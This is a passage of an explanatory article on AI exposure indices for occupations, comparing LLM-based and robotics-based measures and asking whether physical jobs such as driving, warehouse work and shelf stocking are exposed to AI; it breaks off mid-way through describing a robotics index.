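# Are only cognitive jobs exposed to AI? The evidence on driving, warehouse work and shelf stocking

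## What it means for a job to be exposed to AI

Exposure to artificial intelligence (AI) is the degree to which AI could do, or help with, the tasks that make up a job. Economists have published many indices of it since the early 2010s, and policymakers use them to judge which workers may need retraining. Most of the recent indices put office and professional occupations near the top and manual occupations near the bottom. This pattern has led to the claim, now common in public debate, that AI threatens cognitive work, which mainly involves handling information, but not physical work, which involves moving, handling or steering things.

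The claim that only cognitive jobs are exposed may be true of AI in general, or it may result from what researchers chose to measure. Most of the recent indices measure exposure to large language models (LLMs), systems trained on text and often images that produce text, code or instructions. An LLM on its own cannot lift a box, but robots and driverless vehicles also run on AI, and their makers aim them at driving, warehouse work and shop work. The answer also depends on what "exposed" means. People use it to mean that a machine can do a task, that firms use the machine, or that workers lose by it, and these do not always occur together.

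### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually ask which of a job's tasks a machine can do, rather than whether it can do the whole job. This approach owes much to *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), which treats work as a series of tasks, such as moving an object, performing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy. *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021) represents an occupation as a vector of tasks, which is a list with a number beside each task. It groups the tasks into physical tasks, which act on material things; intellectual tasks, which act on ideas or information; and social tasks, which act on relations with people.

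Most jobs mix different kinds of tasks. A delivery driver loads the van, drives it, finds the right door, carries the parcel there, and then gets a signature or works out what to do if the customer is out. A machine might be able to do one of these tasks years before it can do another.

To get from tasks to a ranking of jobs, somebody has to score the tasks and add up the scores. Researchers at the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, describe the usual procedure in the ILO's *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026). Experts, workers or an AI model judge how far the technology could do each task. The researchers then average the judgements, giving more weight to the tasks that matter more in the occupation. The tasks and weights usually come from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. In symbols, if task *i* has exposure score *eᵢ* (from 0 to 1) and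 importance *wᵢ*, then

exposure of the job = (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Some indices score the abilities a job needs, such as oral comprehension or arm–hand steadiness, instead of its tasks, but they add up the scores in much the same way.

Invented numbers for the delivery driver show how much depends on the technology that the raters have in mind:

| Task | Weight | LLM only | LLM and driverless van | LLM, driverless van and loading robot |
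|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Loading | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Finding the door and carrying the parcel | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dealing with the customer | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Exposure of the job** | | **0.08** | **0.42** | **0.67** |

The driver's day is identical in all three columns. The score rises eightfold because the raters counted more machines.

An average of this kind also assumes that an employer can automate each task separately. If a van drives itself but a person must still carry parcels up the stairs, the company has to keep someone in the van and may save little. The opposite mistake is to assume that a machine must copy everything the worker does. Autor and colleagues give the example of cash machines, which took over many of a bank teller's functions without being able to check a signature or make polite conversation. Similarly, a delivery company could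 avoid carrying parcels to the door by asking customers to collect them from a locker.

### Exposure, adoption and displacement

Exposure refers to what a technology could do. Adoption means that employers use it, and displacement means that workers lose jobs, hours or pay because a machine does tasks they used to do. A high exposure score does not imply adoption or displacement.

Exposure indices generally leave out wages and machine prices, so a task can score high even where a person does it more cheaply than any machine. The ILO researchers note that the indices also leave out regulation, infrastructure and the way firms organise work. These omissions are important for physical work because a firm can give office staff a chatbot by buying a subscription, whereas a warehouse has to buy robots and perhaps rebuild the shelving around them.

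Even full adoption of AI need not shrink an occupation. Tolan and colleagues point to the elasticity of demand, meaning how much more of something customers buy when its price falls. If driverless vans made delivery much cheaper, people might order so many more parcels that companies needed more workers to load and carry them, though fewer to drive. Whether this would happen is an empirical question that can't be answered from task scores.

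Workers can also be displaced from jobs with almost no exposure. The ILO's example is the typewriter mechanic, whose work disappeared because offices replaced typewriters with computers, not because robots took over aligning keys and repairing ribbon mechanisms.

Some researchers use "exposure" to mean the risk of automation, others the scope for AI to assist a worker, and others the likelihood that the job will change. The ILO brief notes that policymakers often treat these meanings as interchangeable. It recommends reading exposure scores as early warnings of change in a job's tasks, and comparing them with data on AI adoption, employment and wages before drawing conclusions about lost jobs.

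### How the ranking of jobs turned over

The occupations that economists considered most at risk have changed twice in about twenty years, and drivers moved each time.

In 2003, Autor and colleagues divided tasks into routine and nonroutine, with manual and cognitive work in both categories. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, as with bookkeeping and repetitive assembly. Driving through city traffic was nonroutine because nobody could write down the rules. Their table of predictions lists truck driving and janitorial work as nonroutine manual tasks, with "limited opportunities for substitution or complementarity". It lists picking and sorting, the core of much warehouse work, as routine, with "substantial substitution" expected.

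Their model puts the idea in one equation:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Here Q is output, L_R is routine labour, L_N is nonroutine labour, C is computer capital, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Computer capital is added to routine labour, so one can replace the other unit for unit. When computers get cheaper, firms buy more of them and the wage for a unit of routine work falls with their price. Nonroutine labour multiplies the bracket, so each hour of it becomes more productive as the bracket grows. The model mainly covers routine tasks and nonroutine analytic and interactive ones. It largely leaves out nonroutine manual work such as truck driving, because the three economists judged that computers neither strongly replaced nor strongly helped people in that work.

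In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) argued that this line was out of date because machines could now learn many nonroutine tasks from data. Levy and Murnane had written in 2004 that it was hard to imagine finding the rules for a left turn against oncoming traffic, but in October 2010 Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Frey and Osborne argued that three "engineering bottlenecks" remained: perception and manipulation (how a robot grasps, moves and uses objects), creative intelligence and social intelligence.

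Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical classifier to predict those labels from nine O*NET variables, among them finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, and applied it to 702 occupations. They put 47 percent of US employment at high risk, meaning a probability of automation of 0.7 or more. They expected the first wave of automation to include transport and logistics, along with office support and factory production. Forklift and other industrial truck operators scored 0.93, taxi drivers 0.89, labourers who move freight and stock by hand 0.85, and drivers of heavy trucks 0.79. Delivery drivers, at 0.69, were just below the high-risk threshold, while stock clerks and order fillers scored 0.64 and lawyers 0.035. In *Future of Employment Presentation Slides*, Frey and Osborne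 also thought that machines might take over some truck-loading and shelf-stacking.

These precise-looking figures deserve limited weight. None of the nine variables measures steering, walking or lifting, so the classifier had little information for distinguishing one physical job from another. Its results could also contradict its training labels, as with waiters, who were labelled as not automatable but received 0.94. Nor was the 47 percent a forecast of job losses. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and gave the time scale as an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". By the time the study appeared in a journal as Frey and Osborne (2017), people had long been citing the 47 percent without these qualifications.

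Later indices, built around newer AI and especially LLMs, gave higher exposure scores to well-paid desk work. The ILO brief reports a correlation of −0.56 between Frey and Osborne's scores and occupations' wages, meaning that lower-paid jobs tend to be rated more at risk. The correlation with wages is 0.54 for an index by Felten, Raj and Seamans that links AI applications to human abilities, and 0.42 for an LLM index by Eloundou and colleagues. Business, finance, computing, mathematics and education now have the highest scores.

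The reversal seems real when checked against the original papers, but less complete than a short summary suggests. Frey and Osborne devoted several pages to the automation of nonroutine cognitive tasks, although the ILO researchers write that experts at the time assumed most such tasks would stay out of reach. They scored paralegals and accountants at 0.94 and insurance underwriters at 0.99, so many desk jobs already ranked near the top in 2013. In later indices, more of the higher professions joined them and manual jobs fell in the rankings. The contrast between "older" and "newer" indices also depends heavily on Frey and Osborne's study, because the other early measure in the comparison, by Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, has a correlation with wages of only −0.07. Wages are also only a rough guide to whether work is cognitive or physical, because many clerical jobs pay badly.

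The fall in the drivers' ranking is weak evidence about whether driving can be automated, because an index of what language models can do would rank truck drivers low whether or not driverless trucks existed.

### Moravec's paradox

An older argument for thinking that physical work is safer does not depend on the choice of index. Machines have found it very hard to do things that people find easy, such as seeing, walking and picking up a cup, but they do well at some things that people find hard, such as chess and calculation. This is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. The robotics company Physical Intelligence illustrates it with chess, where choosing the move is easy for a machine and picking up the piece is difficult.

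In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalled that in the early 1970s researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to computers whose reasoning programs already performed about as well as college freshmen. The best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. He estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, roughly equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as proving theorems, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the world.

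Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the human brain have become so efficient at both that people don't notice the skill involved. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and it looks harder than it is because people are not very good at it.

Another explanation is that people can't fully put their skills into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell"; a course in the theory of the motorcar, for example, can't give someone a driver's skill. Autor and colleagues used this idea of tacit knowledge to explain why driving was hard to program. It was a good explanation when programmers had to write the rules, but Tolan and colleagues note that machine learning weakens it, because a learning system can infer unstated rules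 from examples.

The problem then becomes finding the examples. The roboticist Ken Goldberg argues in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) that robots have nothing like the amount of text and pictures that LLMs learned from. According to the abstract of a talk at NYU, the training data of a large vision-language model comes to about 100,000 years when the words and images are converted into time. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026) discusses how little good data exists on robots handling real objects, where friction and touch matter. The 100,000-year figure does not show how much data a robot would need, which might be far less. Scarce data is also a different obstacle from half a billion years of evolution, because companies can collect more data by putting robots to work, which is one of the remedies the NYU abstract describes.

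The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes the paradox in the essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objecting that nobody has ever tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers leave these out because they find them dull or hopeless, and what remains looks like a strong inverse relationship between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines. Narayanan also regards the paradox as false comfort about robots. Computer vision was a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines until deep learning rapidly improved object recognition around 2012.

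The objection seems right about prediction, but it does not refute the narrower observation that robots have lagged behind software for decades, which Narayanan does not dispute. Moravec never thought the lag was permanent. He expected the first general-purpose robots between about 2000 and 2010, and expected their jobs to include fetching goods in warehouses.

How hard a physical task is for a machine also depends on where it takes place. Autor and colleagues cite the economist Herbert Simon's remark that controlling the environment can substitute for flexibility. Frey and Osborne give the example of Kiva Systems, a company that Amazon bought in 2012, which put bar-code stickers on warehouse floors so that its robots could navigate. Supermarkets and warehouses have flat floors and wide aisles, while homes are cluttered. "Physical work" is therefore too broad a category to judge as a whole.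 Moving a shelf across a marked floor and carrying a parcel up a stranger's stairs are both physical tasks, but the second may be much harder for a machine.

### Three readings of the claim

"Only cognitive jobs are exposed to AI" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it are often defending different ones.

The claim that only cognitive jobs are exposed to AI can be read as a claim about large language models (LLMs). It then means that LLMs can do or speed up much of an analyst's work but little of a forklift driver's. The relevant evidence comes from indices that rate LLMs against lists of tasks. Someone could accept this claim and still expect driverless trucks to replace truckers.

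The claim that only cognitive jobs are exposed is much stronger if "AI" includes robots. It then means that no AI system, whatever body it controls, can do a substantial part of physical jobs. LLM indices cannot support this claim because they don't assess robots. Ratings of robots' abilities and costs can, as can controlled tests and the record of machines already working on roads and in warehouses. The answer may well differ between driving a van and unloading it.

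The claim that only cognitive jobs are exposed to AI can be read as a claim about which workers AI has displaced so far. Only data on jobs, hours and pay can support that reading. It could be true even if robots were highly capable, as long as they were still too few or too expensive to displace many workers. It could also be false for office workers, if employers used LLMs widely but kept all their staff.

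A delivery driver could be barely exposed to LLMs but considerably exposed to driverless vans, and still have the same job and wage as five years ago.

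## Indices that find exposure mainly in cognitive work

The claim that only cognitive jobs are exposed to AI rests on two kinds of index. In one, people or AI models judge what AI could do. In the other, researchers count what people already ask a chatbot to do. Manual jobs rank near the bottom of both, mostly because of the instructions the raters follow and because the researchers count the use of chatbots rather than other AI products.

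### Matching AI to abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans published the AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE) in 2021. It links ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and translation, to the abilities that O*NET lists for each occupation. Paid respondents on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, judged whether each application was related to each ability, as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) explains in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026). An occupation scores high if it relies heavily on abilities that the respondents linked to AI.

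AIOE ranks occupations by exposure but does not estimate how much of their work AI could do. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), the scores for 774 occupations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A score of 1 means an occupation is one standard deviation more exposed than average, but AI might be able to do a tenth of that job or nearly all of it.

None of the ten applications controls a robot, so they have little connection to an ability such as arm–hand steadiness. "Related" is also a loose test, because image recognition is related to reading an X-ray whether it replaces the radiologist, helps them, or makes mistakes they have to catch.

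### Halving the time a task takes

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, set a more concrete test: would an LLM at least halve the time a worker needs for a task, with no loss of quality? Their team, most of it at OpenAI, sorted O*NET's 19,265 tasks with three main labels:

- **E0, no exposure:** an LLM would not halve the time, or would make the result worse.
- **E1, direct exposure:** a chatbot alone would halve the time.
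- **E2, exposure through software:** a chatbot alone would not halve the time, but software built on an LLM could, for example by searching a company's records.

A fourth label, E3, covers tasks that need image capabilities. The team merged it with E2 in all its analyses.

An E1 task counts as 1 and an E0 task as 0. The value of an E2 task depends on how much credit to give for software that someone would still have to build, so Eloundou and colleagues calculated three scores for each occupation:

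α = share of tasks labelled E1

β = share labelled E1 + ½ × share labelled E2

ζ = share labelled E1 + share labelled E2

They prefer β, and most later studies use it. In some of their calculations, tasks that O*NET calls "core" to the occupation count double.

The low scores of manual jobs follow almost directly from the instructions. Raters had to imagine a worker with an LLM, a laptop and any software or computer hardware mentioned in the task, but no other physical tools. They had to label a task E0 if it required a high degree of human interaction, such as an in-person demonstration. In one example from the instructions, a factory inspector adjusts, cleans or repairs faulty products. The correct label is E0 because the model lacks "any kind of physicality".

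People familiar with LLM output labelled the tasks, and so did GPT-4. In the human ratings, survey researchers (84 percent), writers and authors (83 percent), and interpreters and translators (82 percent) had the highest β scores. GPT-4 gave mathematicians 100 percent. Thirty-four occupations had no exposed tasks on any of the measures, including dishwashers, short-order cooks, stonemasons, motorcycle mechanics and meat packers. Truck drivers, stockers and warehouse labourers are not on that list, so each of those jobs has some task that an LLM could speed up, according to at least one set of ratings.

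Averages for broad occupational groups show the same divide. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) uses these ratings and reports average scores ranging from 0.07 for construction and extraction occupations to 0.74 for computer and mathematical ones.

The half weight for E2 is a convention, and changing it greatly changes the number of workers counted as exposed. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) recalculated the number of US workers in occupations that score above 0.5 on GPT-4's ratings. They got 5.5 million with E2 tasks at zero weight, 36 million at half weight and 74 million at full weight. They argue that no data can settle which weight is right, because the weight expresses how much a tool that hasn't been built should count today.

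The choice of weight changes how exposed office work appears to be, but it makes little difference to the manual trades. For occupations that people enter through an apprenticeship, the human ratings average 0.01 on α, 0.04 on β and 0.07 on ζ, compared with 0.23, 0.47 and 0.70 for occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree.

### A stocker and a bookkeeper

A small example shows how the rule works. The tasks below are illustrative, not O*NET's own lists, and all of them count equally.

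| Job | Task | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocker | Unload boxes from a pallet | E0 | 0 |
| Stocker | Put goods on the shelves | E0 | 0 |
| Stocker | Move older goods to the front and remove damaged ones | E0 | 0 |
| Stocker | Show a customer where an item is | E0 | 0 |
| Stocker | Check a delivery note against the order | E2 | 0.5 |
| **Stocker** | **Total: 0.5 ÷ 5** | | **0.10** |
| Bookkeeper | Enter invoices in the ledger | E2 | 0.5 |
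| Bookkeeper | Match the bank statement to the ledger | E2 | 0.5 |
| Bookkeeper | Write reminders to customers who have not paid | E1 | 1 |
| Bookkeeper | Turn the month's figures into a short written summary | E1 | 1 |
| Bookkeeper | Take cash and cheques to the bank | E0 | 0 |
| **Bookkeeper** | **Total: 3 ÷ 5** | | **0.60** |

These are β scores. On α, which excludes software that hasn't been built yet, the stocker scores 0 and the bookkeeper scores 0.40. On ζ, the stocker scores 0.20 and the bookkeeper scores 0.80.

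Some of the labels are debatable. A rater who thought that a shop's app could direct customers to the right aisle might choose E2 for the fourth task, which would double the stocker's total. Eloundou and colleagues report that GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on only 66 percent of labels under the β scoring, although their averages for whole occupations were much closer.

Weighting tasks equally can also mislead. Checking delivery notes might take a stocker only ten minutes a day, yet it makes up a fifth of the list. Eloundou and colleagues noticed this problem in their own results, where barbers had "reasonably high exposure".

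### Counting what people use chatbots for

A rating of what an LLM could do may be wrong, so two AI companies have examined records of how LLMs are used. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced a measure called observed exposure in March 2026. It uses work-related conversations with Claude and requests that other companies' software sends to the model.

A task counts only if it appears at least 100 times in the data and Eloundou and colleagues gave it a β score of at least 0.5. Each qualifying task gets a value between 0.5 and 1, which is higher if people mostly hand the task over to Claude and lower if they mostly work on it with Claude. Massenkoff and McCrory then average these values, weighting each task by the estimated share of working time it takes.

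Computer programmers rank first, with 75 percent of their work covered. Customer service representatives rank second, and data entry keyers are also in the top ten, at 67 percent. Thirty percent of US workers, including cooks, bartenders, lifeguards, dishwashers and motorcycle mechanics, have a score of zero. Even in computer and mathematical occupations, Claude covers only 33 percent of tasks, although an LLM could theoretically speed up 94 percent.

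The zeros partly reflect the second test, which gives a task that Eloundou and colleagues labelled E0 a score of zero however often people use Claude for it. This excludes little use, since E0 tasks account for only about 3 percent of Claude's recorded use. But it means that observed exposure can't reveal a manual task that the earlier raters wrongly labelled E0. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) similarly argues that a hybrid score of this kind cannot count as independent evidence of adoption, because it is built partly from theoretical exposure.

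A low score can also reflect slow adoption. Massenkoff and McCrory give the example of authorising drug refills, which an LLM could plausibly speed up but which they never saw Claude do. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) warns that records of use can severely understate what AI can do in sectors where organisations are slow to adopt it.

Microsoft's measure does without Eloundou and colleagues' ratings. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, analysed 200,000 US conversations with the chatbot Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. They used an LLM, GPT-4o, to match each conversation to O*NET's 332 general work activities, such as responding to customer inquiries. An occupation's applicability score is a sum over its activities:

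score = Σ (frequent enough: 1 or 0) × completion × scope × weight

An activity is frequent enough if it makes up at least 0.05 percent of use. Completion is the share of conversations in which Copilot finished the task. Scope is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and the weight reflects the activity's importance in the occupation. For example, a frequent enough activity with 80 percent completion, 50 percent scope and a weight of 0.2 adds 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08 to the occupation's score.

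Tomlinson and colleagues calculate this twice, once for what the user was trying to do and once for what Copilot did, and average the results. They remove physical tasks from the second calculation because a text-based system cannot perform them. Manual jobs still get some credit in the first, because a mechanic, for example, can ask a chatbot for advice about a repair.

The ten highest-scoring occupations include interpreters and translators, writers, mathematicians and customer service representatives. Among broader occupational groups, media and communication workers score 0.38, motor vehicle operators 0.13, and material moving workers, who include stockers and warehouse labourers, 0.07. Grounds maintenance workers and home health aides score 0.04.

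This ranking does not fully fit the claim that AI reaches only cognitive work. Porters, bellhops and concierges score 0.30, slightly above computer occupations at 0.29, presumably because they spend so much time giving people information. Top executives score 0.11 and legal support workers 0.06. The correlation between scores and wages, weighted by employment, is only 0.13. Tomlinson and colleagues conclude that most jobs include some information work and that AI is at least somewhat relevant to most jobs.

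### How the measures differ

BLS compares these four measures with a fifth, by Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, who had GPT-3.5 Turbo apply the time-halving test.

| Measure | What counts as exposure | Who or what judged | Date of AI data | Treatment of physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIOE | An AI application is related to an ability the job needs | Online survey respondents | 2020 | No application controls a robot |
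| Eloundou and colleagues | An LLM, or software built on one, halves the time for a task | People familiar with LLMs; GPT-4 | 2023 | Raters assume no robot |
| Anthropic | People use Claude at work for a task already rated feasible | Claude | 2025 | Tasks labelled E0 score zero |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | Copilot often helps with an activity, and does so successfully | GPT-4o and other models | 2024, with physical tasks classified in 2025 | Physical tasks left out of what Copilot did |

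BLS converts each score to a percentile rank. It takes the median of the three theoretical measures and the median of the two based on use, and then sorts occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure. Combining sources reduces the effect of any one measure's oddities, but the five are not fully independent, because three rely on the time-halving rule. Eisfeldt and colleagues reuse it, and Anthropic uses it to filter its data.

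BLS says that most of the sources for its categories deal only with language, and that the theoretical ones assume AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023. It also says that a "low" rating does not mean an occupation is safe from future technological change. Other users may be less careful. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes a growing gap between what the 2023 scores can show and the policy questions that researchers now use them to answer.

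Updating the assumptions does not bring manual jobs up the ranking. Mouchel and colleagues had seven open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run, rate O*NET's tasks again. The ratings were for a 2026 system that can browse the web and use office software but has no physical sensors or moving parts. In the version the researchers adjusted to match Claude use, some desk jobs' scores changed a lot: paralegals' score rose from 0.53 to 0.86, while court reporters' fell from 0.96 to 0.21. Yet the overall order of occupations stayed close to the original, with a rank correlation of 0.91, and most of the physical tasks still scored near zero.

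### Workers' verdicts on what LLMs produce

Unlike these measures, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is based on asking people who do the job whether the AI's work is good enough. The MIT group first used GPT-4 to identify the O*NET tasks on which an LLM might save at least 10 percent of the time, which made up 63 percent of all tasks. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of those tasks, including all the information needed for an answer, and 41 LLMs released between June 2023 and August 2025 produced responses of up to 700 words.

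People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the responses from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the work with no edits. The results so far cover 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 ratings. Of the responses, 60 percent scored 7 or more.

The ranking of jobs by acceptance rate is almost the reverse of their ranking by exposure. Workers accepted 69 percent of responses in installation, maintenance and repair, the highest rate, followed by 68 percent in construction and extraction and 66 percent in transportation and material moving. They accepted only 56 percent in computer and mathematical jobs and 50 percent in law.

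Mertens and colleagues excluded purely physical tasks, so the success rate for construction covers only the part of the work that someone can put into words, such as a written plan or report. The higher rate for construction therefore does not mean that AI can do more of a builder's job than of a programmer's. The share of the whole job that an LLM can do is the success rate multiplied by the share of tasks it can attempt. If, for example, an LLM could attempt one in five of a builder's tasks and nine in ten of a programmer's, it would do acceptable work on about 14 percent of the builder's tasks (0.2 × 68) and 50 percent of the programmer's (0.9 × 56).

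The gap in success rates is weak evidence by itself, because different people rated each kind of work and programmers may judge a written answer more strictly than builders do. The programmers' tasks were also longer, averaging 20 hours compared with 12 in construction, although length had only a modest effect on success. The study does show that LLMs handle the written side of manual jobs about as well as they handle office work. Manual jobs score low on the indices because they contain little written work, not because LLMs do it badly.

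The success rates probably understate what current models can do. Among the leading models of each period, success on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 percent by the third quarter of 2025. But the rates may overstate success in real work, because the workers judged self-contained exercises in which the researchers supplied information that an employer would have to gather.

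### The case for the cognitive-only view

A defender of the cognitive-only view can argue that the divide reflects something lasting about AI, not just the choice of what to rate. The simplest version of this argument is a rule that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used in 2026 for an online dashboard of US jobs. According to CSEP's *Which Jobs are at Risk From AI?*, the rule scores jobs that someone could do entirely on a computer from a home office at 7 or more out of 10, and hands-on jobs in unpredictable surroundings at 0 or 1.

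The rule makes economic sense because an AI system needs no new equipment to attempt work done wholly on a computer, whereas automating roofing would require a machine for every roof. Eloundou and colleagues suggested in 2023 that LLMs might eventually be able to do any task that people typically do at a computer.

Karpathy had the AI model Gemini Flash apply the rule to descriptions of 342 occupations, which cover 143 million US jobs. Medical transcriptionists scored 10, software developers and office clerks 9, and accountants 8. Janitors, roofers and construction labourers scored 1. About 34 percent of the jobs were in occupations that scored 7 or more.

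CSEP, an Indian think tank, finds that the dashboard broadly agrees with the academic indices. That agreement is weak support for the rule, because Gemini Flash's instructions included it. The rule also gives the lowest scores to physical work in unpredictable places, so it may score warehouse work higher than roofing, because warehouses are more orderly.

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, tried to give the divide a deeper foundation. Schaal wanted an index of what is fundamentally easy to automate, so that it would not go out of date with each new model, and based it on Moravec's paradox and three related ideas. Three AI models scored about 19,000 O*NET tasks from 0 to 2 on four factors:

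- **Performance variance:** how much people differ in their ability to do the task, which Schaal takes as a sign of how recently the skill evolved.
- **Data abundance:** how much digital material exists from which an AI system could learn the task.
- **Tacit knowledge:** how far the task depends on unspoken know-how.
- **Algorithmic gap:** how far the human brain is still more efficient than a neural network at this kind of task.

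A task's exposure is the average of its four scores. Online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers were among the most exposed occupations, while riggers, power-line installers and quarry rock splitters were among the least exposed. The index correlates at 0.72 with Eloundou and colleagues' scores, although Schaal's instructions to the models do not mention halving the time a task takes.

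Schaal treats this correlation as a sign that ratings by AI models are robust, which seems fair. The correlation is much weaker evidence that physical work is inherently hard to automate. The index is based on Moravec's paradox, and AI models apply it to produce the scores, so a low score for riggers follows from the theory and doesn't test it. Data abundance can also change quickly as working robots collect more data. The tacit-knowledge scores run in the opposite direction to the other three, so it is doubtful that the four factors capture one underlying property.

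*Revisiting the occupational impact of AI in the generative AI era* (2026), a European Commission working paper, partly supports the view that only cognitive jobs are exposed to AI. Its index links 352 AI benchmarks to 14 cognitive abilities, and those abilities to 127 occupations. High-skilled occupations are more exposed than elementary ones such as cleaning and labouring. But exposure rose steeply in every category of worker between 2008 and 2024, because almost every job involves some searching, understanding and problem-solving. The index leaves out physical abilities, so it cannot measure progress in robots' strength or dexterity.

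### Do the indices only relabel cognitive work?

Manual jobs may score low because raters mark a job as exposed if it sounds like brainwork, without really assessing AI. Rai (2026) tests this across 773 occupations in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, a note in the Munich RePEc archive of economics papers. Rai compares AIOE and the GPT-4 ratings from Eloundou and colleagues with two simple indices of how much cognitive and manual ability each job requires.

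| Correlation with | Cognitive ability | Manual ability |
|---|---|---|
| AIOE | +0.85 | −0.91 |
| Eloundou and colleagues' GPT-4 ratings | +0.70 | −0.83 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. AIOE therefore shares about 83 percent of its variation with the manual-ability index, which uses no information about AI. The GPT-4 ratings share about 69 percent of theirs with that index.

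Rai also finds that a single underlying factor accounts for about 88 percent of the variation among the AI applications that make up AIOE, although they are supposed to be distinct. Jobs that score high for one application thus tend to score high for all the others. Both measures are higher in better-paid occupations, but when Rai compares jobs that need similar amounts of cognitive ability, the more exposed ones tend to pay less. Studies that use either measure to show that AI favours or threatens well-paid workers may therefore reflect a difference between cognitive and manual jobs.

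The correlations alone do not prove that the scores are uninformative. LLMs work with language and information, so an accurate measure of what they can do should score cognitive jobs high and manual jobs low. A better test is whether the scores can distinguish one cognitive task from another.

Mouchel and colleagues provide such a test, though they designed it for a different purpose. They checked how often the GPT-4 ratings place a task for which people use Claude above one for which they do not. Chance would give 50 percent. Across all tasks, the ratings are right 77 percent of the time, but that figure is inflated because Anthropic's filter removes any use of Claude on E0 tasks. Among the tasks that the ratings call feasible, they are right 54 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. The newer ratings by seven AI models reach 64 to 67 percent. By contrast, the original ratings correctly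 distinguish non-physical tasks from physical ones 82 percent of the time.

This largely supports Rai's complaint about the GPT-4 ratings. They separate desk work from manual work well, but they do not predict well which desk tasks people give to Claude. The test is limited because it covers only one product, Claude, and fewer than 8 percent of the tasks show any recorded use. Even so, the order in which the ratings place accountants, paralegals and court reporters deserves little weight.

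The broad divide between desk and manual jobs has better support. Tomlinson and colleagues found it in Copilot conversations without using the earlier ratings as a filter, and their scores correlate at 0.73 with those ratings. Rai finds a correlation of 0.86 between AIOE and the GPT-4 ratings, but if both mainly track cognitive content, they are not independent evidence for the divide.

These indices can be defended as measures of exposure to software. That defence works well for Eloundou and colleagues, who put LLMs in their title, told raters to assume no physical tools, and wrote that manual work is not exposed to LLMs "for the time being". It works less well for AIOE, which has "AI" in its name and includes image recognition, a technology that driverless vehicles also use. An exposure measure also does not have to match cognitive content closely. Rai does not find a close match in a measure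 that Webb built from the text of patents.

The indices are therefore decent evidence that office work is more exposed to LLMs than manual work is. As with the delivery driver, counting robots could change the result. If raters could also assume a robot that halved the time for unloading boxes, filling shelves and rotating stock, the stocker in the example would score 0.70, while the bookkeeper would still score 0.60.

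## Indices built to measure exposure to robots

In the invented example, the stocker was rated more exposed than the bookkeeper once the raters could assume a robot. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026) measures exposure to robots using real data on 774 US occupations. Its index, Robotics Occupational Exposure (ROE), keeps most of the method of AIOE, which Seamans created with two others, but replaces AIOE's list of AI applications with a list of things robots do. Truck drivers and forklift operators rank near the top, and university teachers near the bottom.

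### From robot capabilities to job scores

AIOE started from an existing list of ten AI applications, but Sartor and colleagues drew up their own list for robots. They collected 78 academic, industry and standards documents and had Google's Gemini model extract the robot capabilities named in each, then merge them into 16. Four concern manipulation: grasping and handling, fine movements within the hand, using tools, and dealing with soft or unpredictable objects. The others include moving over ground, planning a path, seeing, sensing touch and force, reasoning about a task, and helping people physically.

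Another LLM, GPT-OSS-20B, rated how closely each capability relates to each of O*NET's 52 abilities, from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (strongly related). It rated each of the 832 pairs 20 times, five times each in the role of a robotics engineer, an occupational therapist, an industrial engineer and a workplace safety inspector. The pairing of fine hand movement with finger dexterity averaged 4, while the pairing of moving through air or water with written comprehension averaged 0.

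As with the LLM indices, the instructions affect the result. The model had to assume that the robot already had the capability, and to ignore whether present-day robots perform well, what they cost and whether firms would use them. ROE therefore describes physical AI as its developers hope it will become. Physical AI is AI that controls robots and is meant to work across many tasks, objects and places.

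The calculation has three steps. The first adds up the ratings for each ability:

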